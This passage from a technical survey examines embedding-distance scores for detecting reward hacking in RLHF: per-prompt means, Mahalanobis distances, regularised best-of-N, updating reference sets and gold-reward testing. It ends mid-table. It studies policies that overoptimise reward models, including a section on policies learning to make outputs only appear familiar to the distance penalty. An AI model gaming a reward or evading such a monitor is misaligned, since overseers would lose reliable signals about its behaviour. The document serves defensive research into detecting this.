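Suppose one coordinate of the embedding measures how formal a text is. Each prompt has a usual position, the average coordinate of the reference policy's responses to it. Across prompts, the usual positions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Responses to one prompt vary around its usual position with a standard deviation of only 1. The variances add up to 101, so the standard deviation across all responses is 10.05.

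Optimisation now moves a response 5 units from its prompt's usual position. This is 5 standard deviations of that prompt's responses, but only 0.5 standard deviations of the whole set. If all the distributions are Gaussian, distance from the overall mean separates such responses from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, while distance from the prompt's usual position has an AUROC above 0.999.

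Drift can even reduce the distance. If a is the prompt's usual position and b is the response's deviation from it, the squared distance from the overall mean is

(a + b)² / 101 = (a² + 2ab + b²) / 101.

The a² term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in policy training like any prompt-level penalty. The b² term is the part the developer wants. The 2ab term does not cancel, and it can be negative. If the usual answer to a fish soup request is at −10 and the policy moves to −5, then b² is 25 but 2ab is −100, and the distance falls from 1.0 to 0.5. A shift of +5 reduces the distance for the 40% of prompts whose usual position is below −2.5. A penalty on this distance would reward the drift on those prompts, and it would pull every answer towards the average answer to all prompts.

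With many coordinates, the covariance matrix of the whole set is the sum of a between-prompt matrix and a within-prompt matrix. The Mahalanobis distance is insensitive to drift only along directions in which prompts differ a lot. Few prompts normally get an answer with forty compliments, so drift toward such answers would probably still produce a large distance. This may be why Miao and colleagues could detect hacked responses with a single SFT mean. Changes in formality or technical detail are easier to miss because these normally vary more from prompt to prompt.

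An alarm can avoid part of the problem by averaging. The mean of 400 responses to randomly chosen prompts has a standard error of 0.5, so a 5-unit shift shared by all prompts is easy to detect. But averaging fails if the policy moves in different directions on different prompts, and it doesn't show which responses to penalise.

### The size of the split in real embeddings

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much of the distance between responses comes from the prompt. The study embedded 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, using a general encoder from OpenAI. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired responses from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models to the same prompt had average similarities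 of 0.71 to 0.82. Replacing the policy with another company's model therefore moves the embedding less than changing the prompt does.

Much of the similarity between responses to the same prompt comes from the shared prompt, so high similarity doesn't mean that they express the same idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt, against about 0.11 for responses to different prompts.

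We can convert these similarities to variances because, for vectors of length 1, the average of 1 minus the cosine equals the variance summed over all coordinates. A similarity of 0.11 between prompts gives a total variance of 0.89, and a similarity of 0.8 within prompts gives a within-prompt variance of 0.20. The remaining 0.69, or 78% of the total, is variation between prompts. A shift in a typical direction would then look about half as large when measured against the whole set as when measured against responses to the same prompt. The tenfold reduction in the formality example is more extreme, but individual directions can differ greatly from the average.

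A reward model may discard some of the topic information that a general encoder preserves, so the split between within-prompt and between-prompt variance should be measured in the embedding that the score will use. Measuring it takes two reference-policy responses to each of a few thousand prompts. Along any direction in the embedding, the within-prompt variance is half the average squared difference between the two responses, and the between-prompt variance is the total variance minus the within-prompt variance.

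### Subtracting the prompt's own mean

The most direct remedy is to generate K responses to each training prompt with the reference policy, store their mean embedding, and subtract it from the embedding of every new response to that prompt. A single stored response can also serve as the reference, as in the difference scores described earlier, but a mean is less noisy. If a drifted response lies 2 within-prompt standard deviations from the usual position for its prompt, the AUROC is 0.73 with one stored response, 0.82 with four and 0.83 with eight. Knowing the usual position exactly would give 0.86, so there is little reason to store more than eight.

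For 20,000 prompts and K = 8, the developer must generate 160,000 responses and run each one through the embedding network. Storing the means takes only 164 megabytes if each has 4,096 coordinates at 16-bit precision. In best-of-N selection, the candidates already come from the reference policy, so the developer can use their mean without generating or embedding more responses.

The score also needs a covariance matrix. Eight responses vary along at most seven directions around their mean, far too few to estimate a matrix for each prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 60 to 110 principal components were needed to explain 90% of the variance among 750 responses to a single request for a metaphor. The solution is to pool the deviations over all P prompts:

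Σ_W = (1 / (P(K − 1))) Σ_x Σ_i (e_xi − ē_x)(e_xi − ē_x)ᵀ,

where e_xi is the embedding of the i-th response to prompt x and ē_x is the mean for that prompt. The squared distance of a new response is then

D_W² = (K / (K + 1)) · (e − ē_x)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (e − ē_x).

The factor K/(K + 1) corrects for the error in the stored mean. Dividing by PK instead of P(K − 1) would make the variances 12.5% too small with eight samples and 50% too small with two.

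If both responses in each preference pair came from the reference policy, the pairs are enough to estimate Σ_W without any new responses. The average of z zᵀ over the pairs is then twice Σ_W, because the difference between two independent responses has twice the variance of one. Miao and colleagues need the same factor of two in their theoretical argument, but for the covariance of the whole SFT set instead of Σ_W.

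Pooling assumes that responses vary equally on every prompt, which is rarely true. Suppose the within-prompt standard deviation is 2 for poems and 0.2 for answers to arithmetic questions, with equal numbers of each. The pooled standard deviation is then 1.42. A poem 2 within-prompt standard deviations from its prompt's mean scores 2.8, while an arithmetic answer 5 within-prompt standard deviations from its prompt's mean scores only 0.7. One correction is to divide each prompt's squared distances by the average squared distance of its own reference responses. This requires estimating only one extra number per prompt rather than a whole matrix. With few samples, it is safer to shift that number partway towards the average over all prompts.

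A mean can also misrepresent a prompt with several good answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected responses to a prompt for a metaphor about time, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. The mean would lie near the river responses, so a good weaver metaphor could look unusual. Using distance to the nearest reference response would help only if the reference samples included a weaver metaphor, and eight samples from that mix would include none about 31% of the time.

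### Using similar prompts or predicting the usual response

A deployed system receives prompts for which nobody has stored any responses. Most preference datasets also contain only two responses per prompt, often from other models. In these cases the developer can borrow responses from similar prompts:

1. Embed every prompt in the reference set, without its response.
2. For a new prompt, find the 20 or so nearest reference prompts.
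3. Subtract the mean embedding of their responses from the new response's embedding.
4. Measure the remainder with a covariance matrix of such remainders, computed on reference prompts with their own responses left out of the mean.

Comparing a response with answers to similar prompts requires no new responses, and searching 20,000 prompt embeddings takes little time compared with running a language model. It also works with the preference dataset as the reference set, so it can measure whether labels cover this kind of answer to this kind of request. But prompts on the same topic may require different answers. For example, a request for a goldfish poem is close to a request for advice on feeding goldfish, though one needs verse and the other needs instructions. If even the nearest prompts are far away, the comparison means little, and the developer should report the prompt as unfamiliar.

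Another option is to train a model to predict the usual response embedding from the prompt. If p(x) is the prompt's embedding, a linear version chooses the matrix A that minimises

average of ‖e(x, y) − A p(x)‖² + λ‖A‖²,

and then computes a Mahalanobis distance from the residual e(x, y) − A p(x). One response per prompt is enough, because the regression averages out the variation between responses. In a decoder-only reward model, the vector of the prompt's last token can serve as p(x), and it comes from the same forward pass as the response's embedding.

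The residual covariance must come from prompts held out from the regression fit. With 4,096 inputs, 20,000 training prompts and no λ term, the residual variances would be about 20% too small on the training prompts and 26% too large on new ones. Reducing p(x) to a few hundred principal components makes this gap much smaller.

The closest method with published results is caution, the prediction-error penalty of Yu and colleagues. Its predictor takes both the prompt and the response as input. A predictor given only the prompt makes the same prediction for every response to that prompt, so it can't learn to reproduce the features of unusual responses. However, good results for caution don't show that a prompt-only predictor would work.

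The table applies each comparison to the 5-unit shift in the formality example. The errors assumed for the last two rows are only illustrations.

| Comparison | Extra data | Extra work per response | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set | None | None | 0.5 |
| Mean of eight responses to the same prompt | Eight reference-policy responses per prompt | Subtract a stored mean | 4.7 |
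| Nearest prompts, with a typical error of 3 units in the usual position | None | Search the prompt embeddings | 1.6 |
| Prediction that explains 95% of the variation between prompts | None, if the set has one response per prompt | Multiply by one matrix | 2.0 |

### Wasserstein-regularised best-of-N

Best-of-N selection makes a same-prompt comparison easy, because all the candidates answer one prompt. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, choose the candidate with the highest value of

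r(x, y) + β · average over candidates y′ of cos(e(y), e(y′)),

where the embeddings come from a general sentence encoder and β sets the strength of the preference for typical responses. Maximising the second term alone is minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that selects the candidate most similar to the rest.

This term is closely related to the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If a policy always gives response y, all the probability on the N samples has to move to y. There is only one way to do this, so the Wasserstein distance is the average distance from the samples to y. If distance is measured as 1 minus cosine similarity, a higher average similarity means a lower Wasserstein distance.

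In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) interpret the penalty as protection against the worst plausible error in the reward. Suppose the errors for two responses never differ by more than β times the distance between them. Then the error for y is at most the average error over the candidates plus β times the average distance from y to them. The average error is the same for every candidate, so subtracting the penalty ranks candidates by their worst-case reward. The argument fails if responses with nearly identical embeddings can have very different errors, for example when the encoder does not represent the feature that the reward model overrates.

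Jinnai and colleagues tested the method on 128 responses per prompt from Mistral 7B and Dolly 3B. They selected responses using three fairly weak reward models, with a stronger one, Eurus, as the gold model. The method beat ordinary best-of-N in most settings. DPO training also gave better results when the chosen responses came from this method rather than from ordinary best-of-N. A KL penalty on individual responses usually did not help. That penalty depends on the probability of the exact text, so changing "I will" to "I'll" can change the penalty while hardly moving the embedding.

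The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and the dataset, partly because reward models use different scales. It had to be chosen on separate prompts scored by the gold model, though as few as ten prompts were enough for a good choice. For one reward model, the best value on all three datasets was 20, the largest tried, so a stronger penalty might have worked better.

The later evaluation by Ichihara and colleagues was less favourable. They added two reward models and, for comparison, a simple length penalty that subtracts β/length from the reward and so discourages short responses. The table shows how often each method beat ordinary best-of-N when scored by Eurus, with ties counted as half a win. The first number in each cell is for the Wasserstein penalty and the second is for the length penalty.

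| Reward model | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 50.6 / 52.0 | 52.1 / 52.2 | 52.5 / 52.7 |
| SHP-Large | 50.2 / 50.3 | 62.2 / 54.8 | 52.4 / 49.9 |
| SHP-XL | 49.0 / 50.2 | 57.1 / 54.2 | 50.1 / 50.8 |
| PairRM | 50.7 / 50.1 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.1 / 50.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 49.9 / 50.8 | 49.9 / 51.6 | 49.9 / 50.2 |

Ten of the fifteen Wasserstein results are within one point of 50%. The averages are 51.8% for the Wasserstein penalty and 51.3% for the length penalty, which doesn't compare responses. The one large gain, 62.2%, came with a nearly useless reward model. Its rank correlation with Eurus was only 0.09, and a randomly chosen response beat the response it scored highest 52.7% of the time. The Wasserstein penalty did not help the most accurate reward model, RM-Mistral-7B.

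Liu and colleagues found a much larger benefit on AlpacaFarm with their own reward model, a linear head on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the average Eurus reward of the selected responses.

| N | Reward alone | With Wasserstein penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 387.2 | 295.2 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 358.8 | 322.0 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 359.9 | 317.2 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 352.9 | 314.4 |
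| 128 | 244.3 | 342.5 | 298.0 |

The Wasserstein penalty was clearly better than the length penalty here, but it did not prevent overoptimisation. Its result fell by 45 points between N = 20 and N = 128. A larger group is more likely to contain a response with an extreme reward, which may outweigh a penalty of fixed strength. The two evaluations together suggest that typicality helps most when the reward model is poor, so the method needs testing with the reward model the developer will use.

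### Cost and the limits of comparing candidates

Jinnai and colleagues list the quadratic cost of their method as a limitation. Comparing every pair among 128 candidates takes 8,128 similarity calculations, and doubling N roughly quadruples the number. With cosine similarity this is unnecessary. If c is the mean of the candidates' embeddings, each scaled to length 1, then the average similarity of u to the candidates is uᵀc. Since

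‖u − c‖² = 1 − 2uᵀc + ‖c‖²,

the candidate with the highest average similarity is also the one closest to the mean. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, use this equivalence to select answers with one comparison per candidate. Similarity measures that need a network to read both texts together still require all the pairs.

Their method embeds only the final answers and uses no reward model. Averaged over five benchmarks, it raised accuracy from 51.6% with majority voting to 57.0% for Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 53.6% to 56.7% for Llama 3.2 3B. But Llama reached 58.3% with a single answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. The theoretical guarantee for the unweighted mean also requires more than half of the candidates to be correct, and if most share the same mistake, the method selects an answer with that mistake.

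*Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses closeness to the group's centre as the reward in GRPO. The method scales each solution's last-token vector to length 1, then repeatedly recomputes the centre with less weight on distant solutions. The amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the group. In a test on GSM8K, 913 correct solutions lay an average of 0.249 from the centre and 34 incorrect ones lay an average of 1.029 away. However, the centre was almost certain to lie among the correct solutions because they outnumbered the incorrect ones by 27 to 1, so the test provides little evidence about problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

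On GSM8K, a Qwen 3 4B policy trained this way reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 79.9% when a rule checked the answers. But the method is a poor safeguard against drift, because the centre is computed from the current policy's responses and so moves with the policy. To detect drift during reinforcement learning, a developer needs stored responses from the reference policy.

### What a single mean cannot show

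The experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, in which the most conservative policy showed the most reward hacking, illustrates how hard it is to interpret distance from one overall mean. The three policies were versions of Qwen 3 14B trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, with a higher β for more conservative training. Optimisation then used GSM8K problems and three small reward models, also trained on UltraFeedback. They measured distance as the cosine distance to one average of UltraFeedback embeddings, and disagreement as the standard deviation of the three rewards for a response.

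| β | Distance | Disagreement | Hacking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

As training became more conservative, distance fell while disagreement and damage rose. Sahoo and colleagues report this ordering as statistically significant, but it would arise by chance one time in six. The three measures aren't independent evidence either, because they describe the same three policies.

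The damage measure is also fragile. It divides the reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up only the positive gaps. For the least conservative policy, the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests that the starting accuracy was zero and the division used a tiny constant instead. If so, any step with a correct answer would have added nothing to the damage total, and the figure of 31.1 could be much too low.

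Even if the ordering is real, the distances can't explain it. They were measured before the policies were optimised against the reward models, so they don't show where the hacked responses ended up. All the responses answered mathematics problems, while UltraFeedback covers many subjects, so much of the distance may reflect the subject. A policy that wrote chattier solutions could move closer to the UltraFeedback mean without the labels covering its answers any better. The average distance also doesn't show how the responses are spread, since a policy that repeats one narrow style can have the same average as one that writes in many styles.

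The experiment would be more informative if it stored several responses to each problem from the model before DPO, subtracted their mean, and tracked the within-prompt distance throughout optimisation. Comparing this distance with reward errors at each stage would show whether the policies hacked the reward models without moving far, or moved in ways that were not visible in the distance from the overall mean.

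## Updating the reference set as the policy and reward model change

A distance score goes out of date when the policy or the reward model changes. As optimisation moves the policy away from the reference set, the growing distance may reflect either better responses or exploitation of the reward model, and developers need new labels to tell which. Retraining the reward model changes its embedding space, so the stored vectors no longer match the ones it computes for new text. Recomputing the stored vectors fixes this mismatch.

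### When the policy moves

The same amount of movement away from the SFT model can be harmful under one reward model and harmless under another. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labeling and training. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the pairs. They then trained a much smaller reward model on the labels and used it in PPO. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive at the same divergence. Embedding distance from SFT responses is a different measure, but it is ambiguous in the same way.

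New labels reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. The gains flattened after three rounds, and in every round the small model's rewards diverged from the gold rewards again at high KL.

A developer who sees distances grow can ask people to compare 200 of the distant responses with the reference policy's responses to the same prompts. If the reward model ranks about 75% of these pairs correctly by their judgments, the standard error is 3 percentage points, small enough to reveal a large drop from its usual accuracy. If accuracy has not dropped, the larger distances are probably harmless.

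### When the reward model changes

Suppose that retraining multiplies every embedding by 1.5 and divides the weights φ by 1.5, so all rewards stay the same. In the toy case at the start, the reference set had a mean of (8, 4) and standard deviations of 4 and 1. Item D, which was exactly at the mean, moves to (12, 6). With the old mean and covariance, its Mahalanobis distance rises from 0 to 2.24. Recomputing the mean and covariance from the new embeddings returns the distance to 0.

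Recomputation removes the effect of any invertible linear change to the embedding. But retraining also moves some texts closer together and others farther apart, so distances from two versions aren't comparable even after recomputation. If the average distance rises from 11 to 12 after an update, the developer can score the same saved responses with both versions to see how much of the rise comes from the new embedding. For tracking a long-term trend, it is simpler to measure distance in a frozen network, such as the original SFT model.

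If retraining changes only the linear head, the stored embeddings and the matrix M remain valid, but H becomes invalid if it includes the weights p(1 − p).

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, freezes the reward model's language model but mixes in information from the policy's hidden states before computing the reward. The mixture changes throughout training, so the final vector changes even for a fixed text. Distances measured before the mixing stay comparable during training, but they leave out part of what determines the reward.

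### What to update after each event

The table separates the two kinds of reference set, because label coverage and policy movement go out of date at different times.

| Event | Preference data (label coverage) | Reference-policy samples (movement) |
|---|---|---|
| New labels arrive | Keep them aside until the reward model has trained on them | No change |
| The reward model is new | Use the pairs that trained this version, and embed them again | Embed the saved responses again |
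| The reference policy is new | No change | Generate and embed new responses, but keep the old set as well |

After either set changes, the developer should recompute its mean, covariance and alarm threshold, using held-out responses for the threshold. A new reward model also needs a new penalty strength γ, because the scales of both the reward and the distance may have changed. These updates require the original texts, so the developer should store the texts as well as the vectors.

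The current reward model may have been trained on only some of the collected pairs. Wolf and colleagues compared training on labels from all rounds, labels from only the latest round, and a fixed-size sample from every round, and found that using all the labels worked best. A developer who trains a fresh reward model on only the latest labels should remove the older pairs from the reference set.

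The old reference-policy samples are worth keeping because small changes between updates can accumulate. If each new reference policy lies 2 standard deviations from the last, four updates can move the policy 8 standard deviations from the original, while no comparison between consecutive policies exceeds 2. Overoptimised behaviour can also become part of the baseline. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, overoptimised policies were hard to recover, and restarting from the SFT model was the most robust choice.

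*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that scores written critiques and is updated during policy training, before it scores each new batch, so that it keeps up with the policy writing them. A distance score for this model needs its statistics recomputed after each update and before the model scores the batch.

If the embeddings are frozen, adding an example with embedding e to M doesn't require inverting the matrix again:

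(M + e eᵀ)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − (M⁻¹ e eᵀ M⁻¹) / (1 + eᵀ M⁻¹ e).

With 4,096 coordinates, this takes tens of millions of multiplications instead of tens of billions.

### Why unlabelled samples silence the alarm

The same formula shows what goes wrong when a developer adds the policy's responses without labels. If a response has the score s = √(eᵀM⁻¹e), adding it to M changes its squared score to

s² / (1 + s²),

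which is below 1 however large s was. In the earlier length example, the response (40, 1) scored 6.3. Adding that one response to the reference set would lower its score to 0.99. Its reward, φᵀe, would be exactly the same as before, and so would any error in it.

The Mahalanobis distance behaves similarly. Suppose the original reference set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and the policy's responses now have a mean of about 5 and the same standard deviation.

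| Share of policy samples in the reference set | Distance of a response at 5 | Distance of a response at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The last column shows that the alarm also becomes less sensitive to further drift in the same direction, because the added samples increase the variance there.

Some recent methods train the reward model on unlabelled samples, using its own scores as labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, which adds a second head that predicts the average reward for a prompt. SAVE treats responses that score well above this prediction as good and those well below it as bad, and training widens the gap. The table gives average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks, with two policies supplying the responses.

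| Reward model | Qwen 2.5 3B policy | Qwen 3 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Highest-scoring response against lowest | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group's mean reward instead of the prediction | 69.0 | 68.6 |

Further training on existing labeled pairs, with no policy samples, reached 76.4, so SAVE's gains are small. A simpler self-labeling method did serious damage. The benchmarks also don't measure accuracy on the drifted policy's responses. An overrated response will usually score above its prompt's average, so SAVE would label it good and raise its reward further.

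R2M had larger gains with self-made labels, raising accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs from 72.3% to 78.6% with a Llama 3 8B policy. But a simpler variant, which updated only the head using the original rewards, lowered the win rate on a summarisation task from 75.2% to 67.0%. Until a developer has checked such a model against outside labels, self-labeled responses don't belong in a set that measures label coverage.

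### When the policy supplies its own training data

Even correct labels may not fix the reward model's errors if the policy determines which responses are labeled. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that retraining on the policy's responses can reinforce the errors that the policy exploits. In the paper's small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. A distance score cannot detect this failure, because the exploited responses are in the training data and so receive low distances.

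Their remedy adjusts each response's reward for the effect that training on it would have on the reward model. The practical version estimates the reward model's error from how its preferences changed at the last update. If that update reduced a response's lead over a reference answer, the response's earlier score was probably too high, and the method lowers its reward. Unlike distances, these leads can be compared across versions of the reward model.

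Gauthier and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with another language model supplying the labels. On 817 TruthfulQA questions, the practical version, which estimates the correction, won 242 comparisons against standard training, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that used the true labels to compute the correction won 440 and lost 256, so the estimate captured only part of the possible gain.

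### Retraining on the most similar pairs

A developer with no budget for new labels can make better use of old ones. *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (Krishna and Sahoo, 2024) proposes Filtered Reward Fine-Tuning, which pauses policy training and has the policy answer the prompts in the preference dataset. An encoder trained to recognise writing style compares each answer with the chosen and rejected responses to the same prompt. The reward model trains on the 2,000 pairs, out of about 75,000, that are most similar to the policy's answers. Policy training then resumes, and the process repeats.

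The experiment used GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 1,000 pairs of answers for each comparison. The table shows win rates after the first and second rounds against ordinary PPO with a reward model trained on either 2,000 random pairs or 75,000 pairs.

| Policy's answer resembles | Against 2,000 random pairs | Against 75,000 pairs | Prompts selected in both rounds |
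|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses | 54%, then 55% | 38%, then 41% | 71% |
| Chosen in half the pairs, rejected in the other half | 50%, then 53% | 36%, then 55% | 51% |
| Rejected response | 53%, then 57% | 37%, then 55% | 62% |
| Chosen response | 56%, then 59% | 40%, then 41% | 59% |

Selecting pairs by similarity worked somewhat better than selecting them at random. Models trained with two of the filters also overtook the model trained on 75,000 pairs, but the filter that did best against random selection was not one of these two. The ranking of the filters is uncertain because the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, and results also vary between training runs. The second round also added an epoch of PPO, so the newly selected pairs may not explain all of the improvement.

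The last column shows that 29% to 49% of the selected prompts changed after a single round, so a selection made before training soon becomes outdated. Because the encoder is separate from the reward model, the stored vectors for the preference data remain valid, and only the policy's answers need to be embedded again. But ranking by similarity returns the 2,000 closest pairs even if the policy has moved far from all of them, so the developer should check the actual distances before relying on old labels.

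### Requesting labels for outliers

When the old pairs are too far away, it makes sense to do the opposite and send the most unusual responses for labeling. In *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues (2025) use an energy score to find likely misjudgments, request labels for those examples, and update both the policy and the reward model. They report better reward-model accuracy on RewardBench and better policies on the LM Eval Harness, a collection of standard tests. Another version of the work reports a gain on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

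If that energy score is computed from the rewards, as LeVine and colleagues' was, its bias towards high-reward responses could make it miss the hacked responses that most need labels.

*Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead selects responses by how much reward models disagree about them. Three reward models score every response that the policy writes during PPO. The method keeps the half with the greatest disagreement, then the half of those whose gradients suggest the greatest benefit to the policy. GPT-4 rates the remaining quarter from 1 to 5, and the reward models train on these ratings before the next round of policy training. The table gives the average reward from a larger gold model on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

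| Method | Gemma 2B reward models | Gemma 7B reward models |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without new labels | 0.62 and 0.59 | 0.64 and 0.74 |
| Retraining on a random quarter | 0.69 and 0.61 | 0.79 and 0.71 |
| Retraining on the selected quarter | 0.83 and 0.80 | 0.91 and 0.88 |

Both retraining methods used the same share of the data, so selection seems to matter more than the extra labels alone. An embedding distance could replace disagreement in the first step, but Sun and colleagues didn't test one.

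Their labels also change what the reference set should contain. Each response receives its own rating, which the reward models learn to predict by minimising squared error. A single response therefore provides information about the weights along its embedding e, not only along a difference vector, so the developer can add e eᵀ for each rated response.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and policy much more often, after every 64 prompts. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, and the algorithm selects the pair on which 100 small reward heads disagree most for labeling. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated human choices, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels using fewer than 20,000. Frequent updates with randomly chosen pairs also beat ordinary training, so selection accounts for only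 part of the gain.

At that pace, 20,000 labels mean about 310 versions of the reward model. Re-embedding 40,000 reference responses for each version would take over 12 million passes through the network. A developer could instead refresh the statistics every 20 updates or so, or embed a random sample of the reference set each time. An alarm based on a frozen encoder doesn't require re-embedding when the reward model changes.

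### When the policy learns to look familiar

A policy trained on r(x, y) − γ · D can raise its score by writing familiar responses or unfamiliar ones that the embedding places close to the reference set. Suppose measured distance is true novelty plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer picks the response with the smallest measured distance from 100, that distance will be about 3.5 below average. True novelty will be only 1.8 below average, and the error accounts for the rest. Reinforcement learning can exploit the error more than this selection does because it can learn which kinds of text produce it.

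Existing experiments show that penalties can help, but not how long they remain reliable. Policies trained with the distance penalty of Miao and colleagues, or with AdvPO, often won comparisons against policies trained without one. In the best-of-N experiments by Yu and colleagues, the penalty still worked at N = 512, but that corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 5.2, and the policy was not trained with the penalty.

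Penalties based on disagreement between reward models have had mixed results. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, two such penalties lowered the gold reward in all four comparisons with the 2B reward models and raised it in three of four with the 7B models. These losses don't show that the policies learned to exploit the uncertainty estimate, since a penalty can also fail because it is too strong or inaccurate. A direct test would train a policy against an embedding distance for a long time while tracking the gold reward and a second distance not used in training.

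The SFT model's distance, suggested earlier as a second alarm, can serve this purpose. If it rises while the penalised distance falls, the policy may be learning to make its outputs only appear familiar. The alarm should use a different embedding from the penalty, because the policy has been trained to keep distances in the penalty's embedding low.

Unusually small distances are also worth checking. With InfoRM's 128 coordinates, only about 1% of SFT responses lie within 9.7 units of the mean. If many of the policy's responses do, the policy may have converged on one safe style. Applying the penalty only above a threshold, such as the typical SFT distance of 11.3, removes the incentive to move closer than that.

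## Testing a distance score before relying on it

A distance score is useful if it predicts where the reward model is wrong, and a high AUROC for separating two datasets doesn't show that it does. To test this directly, the developer saves responses throughout policy training, measures the reward model's error on each, and checks whether more distant responses to the same prompt have larger errors. Measuring the error requires a stand-in for the true reward.

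### The gold-reward method

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the usual stand-in for human labelers, a "gold" reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold reward as chosen. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons, then optimised policies against these models. Because the gold model can easily score any response, researchers can measure the small model's error at every stage of training.

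A reward model's errors are meaningful only if its rewards are on the same scale as the gold rewards. A model that always gave twice the gold reward would rank every pair correctly, yet its measured errors would be as large as the gold rewards. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each model's rewards so that the initial policy's average reward was zero. They also rescaled the small models' rewards to match the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs.

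A developer can apply the method by relabeling the preference dataset with a gold model and training a copy of the reward model on the new labels. The gold reward is then correct by definition, but the test covers the copy rather than the model the developer will use. Alternatively, the developer can keep the real reward model and use a stronger one as the gold model to score the same responses. This tests the model that will be used, but some of the measured error will come from the gold model.

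Neither version detects mistakes that the two models share. If both overrate flattery, a flattering response seems to have no error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that random noise in the gold reward appears as a common component in the estimated errors of all the reward models being tested, so independent errors can look correlated. This noise also makes a good distance score look weaker, because no distance score can predict it. It is worth asking people to judge a few hundred pairs on which the two models disagree.

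### How Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO's score

Zhang and colleagues used the relabeling version to test their score on Anthropic's dialogues (HH) and the Reddit summaries (TL;DR). They used gold models with 13 billion parameters, and a reward model and policy with 7 billion each. They sampled preference labels from the gold model's probabilities and mislabeled 30% of the pairs at random to imitate human disagreement. The resulting reward models ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly on HH and 76% on TL;DR. They ran PPO for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty, which encourages severe overoptimisation.

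Every ten steps, they saved samples and computed the gold reward, the reward model's reward and the AdvPO score. For comparison, they measured the disagreement within two ensembles, one of three 3-billion-parameter reward models and one of three 7-billion-parameter ones. The smaller ensemble has roughly as many parameters in total as the single reward model behind the AdvPO score. The larger one needs far more computing power, and they included it only for completeness.

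On both datasets, the AdvPO score tended to rise as the gap between the reward model's reward and the gold reward grew. Disagreement within the ensemble of smaller models followed this gap less closely, and on TL;DR it did not rise steadily. Using five small models instead of three didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models of this size had not learned the preferences well enough.

A Gaussian process, which estimates uncertainty from a new embedding's distances to 2,000 training examples, did about as well as the AdvPO score on HH. On TL;DR, the two rewards still agreed between steps 100 and 500, but the Gaussian process's uncertainty rose sharply while the AdvPO score stayed low.

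These results show that the AdvPO score can signal overoptimisation during a run, and that some plausible alternatives do so less well. But distance and error may both rise just because training continues. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the initial policy grew steadily throughout reinforcement learning, so it would also correlate with a growing error, as would the step number. Zhang and colleagues don't report the correlation among responses to the same prompt or from the same training step.

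Miao and colleagues avoid part of this problem because the hacked and normal responses they compared both came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. But their comparison still mixes prompts and uses GPT-4's labels for hacking instead of measured reward errors.

### Overall and within-prompt correlation

Suppose a developer measures three responses to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Distances | Errors | Correlation within the prompt |
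|---|---|---|---|
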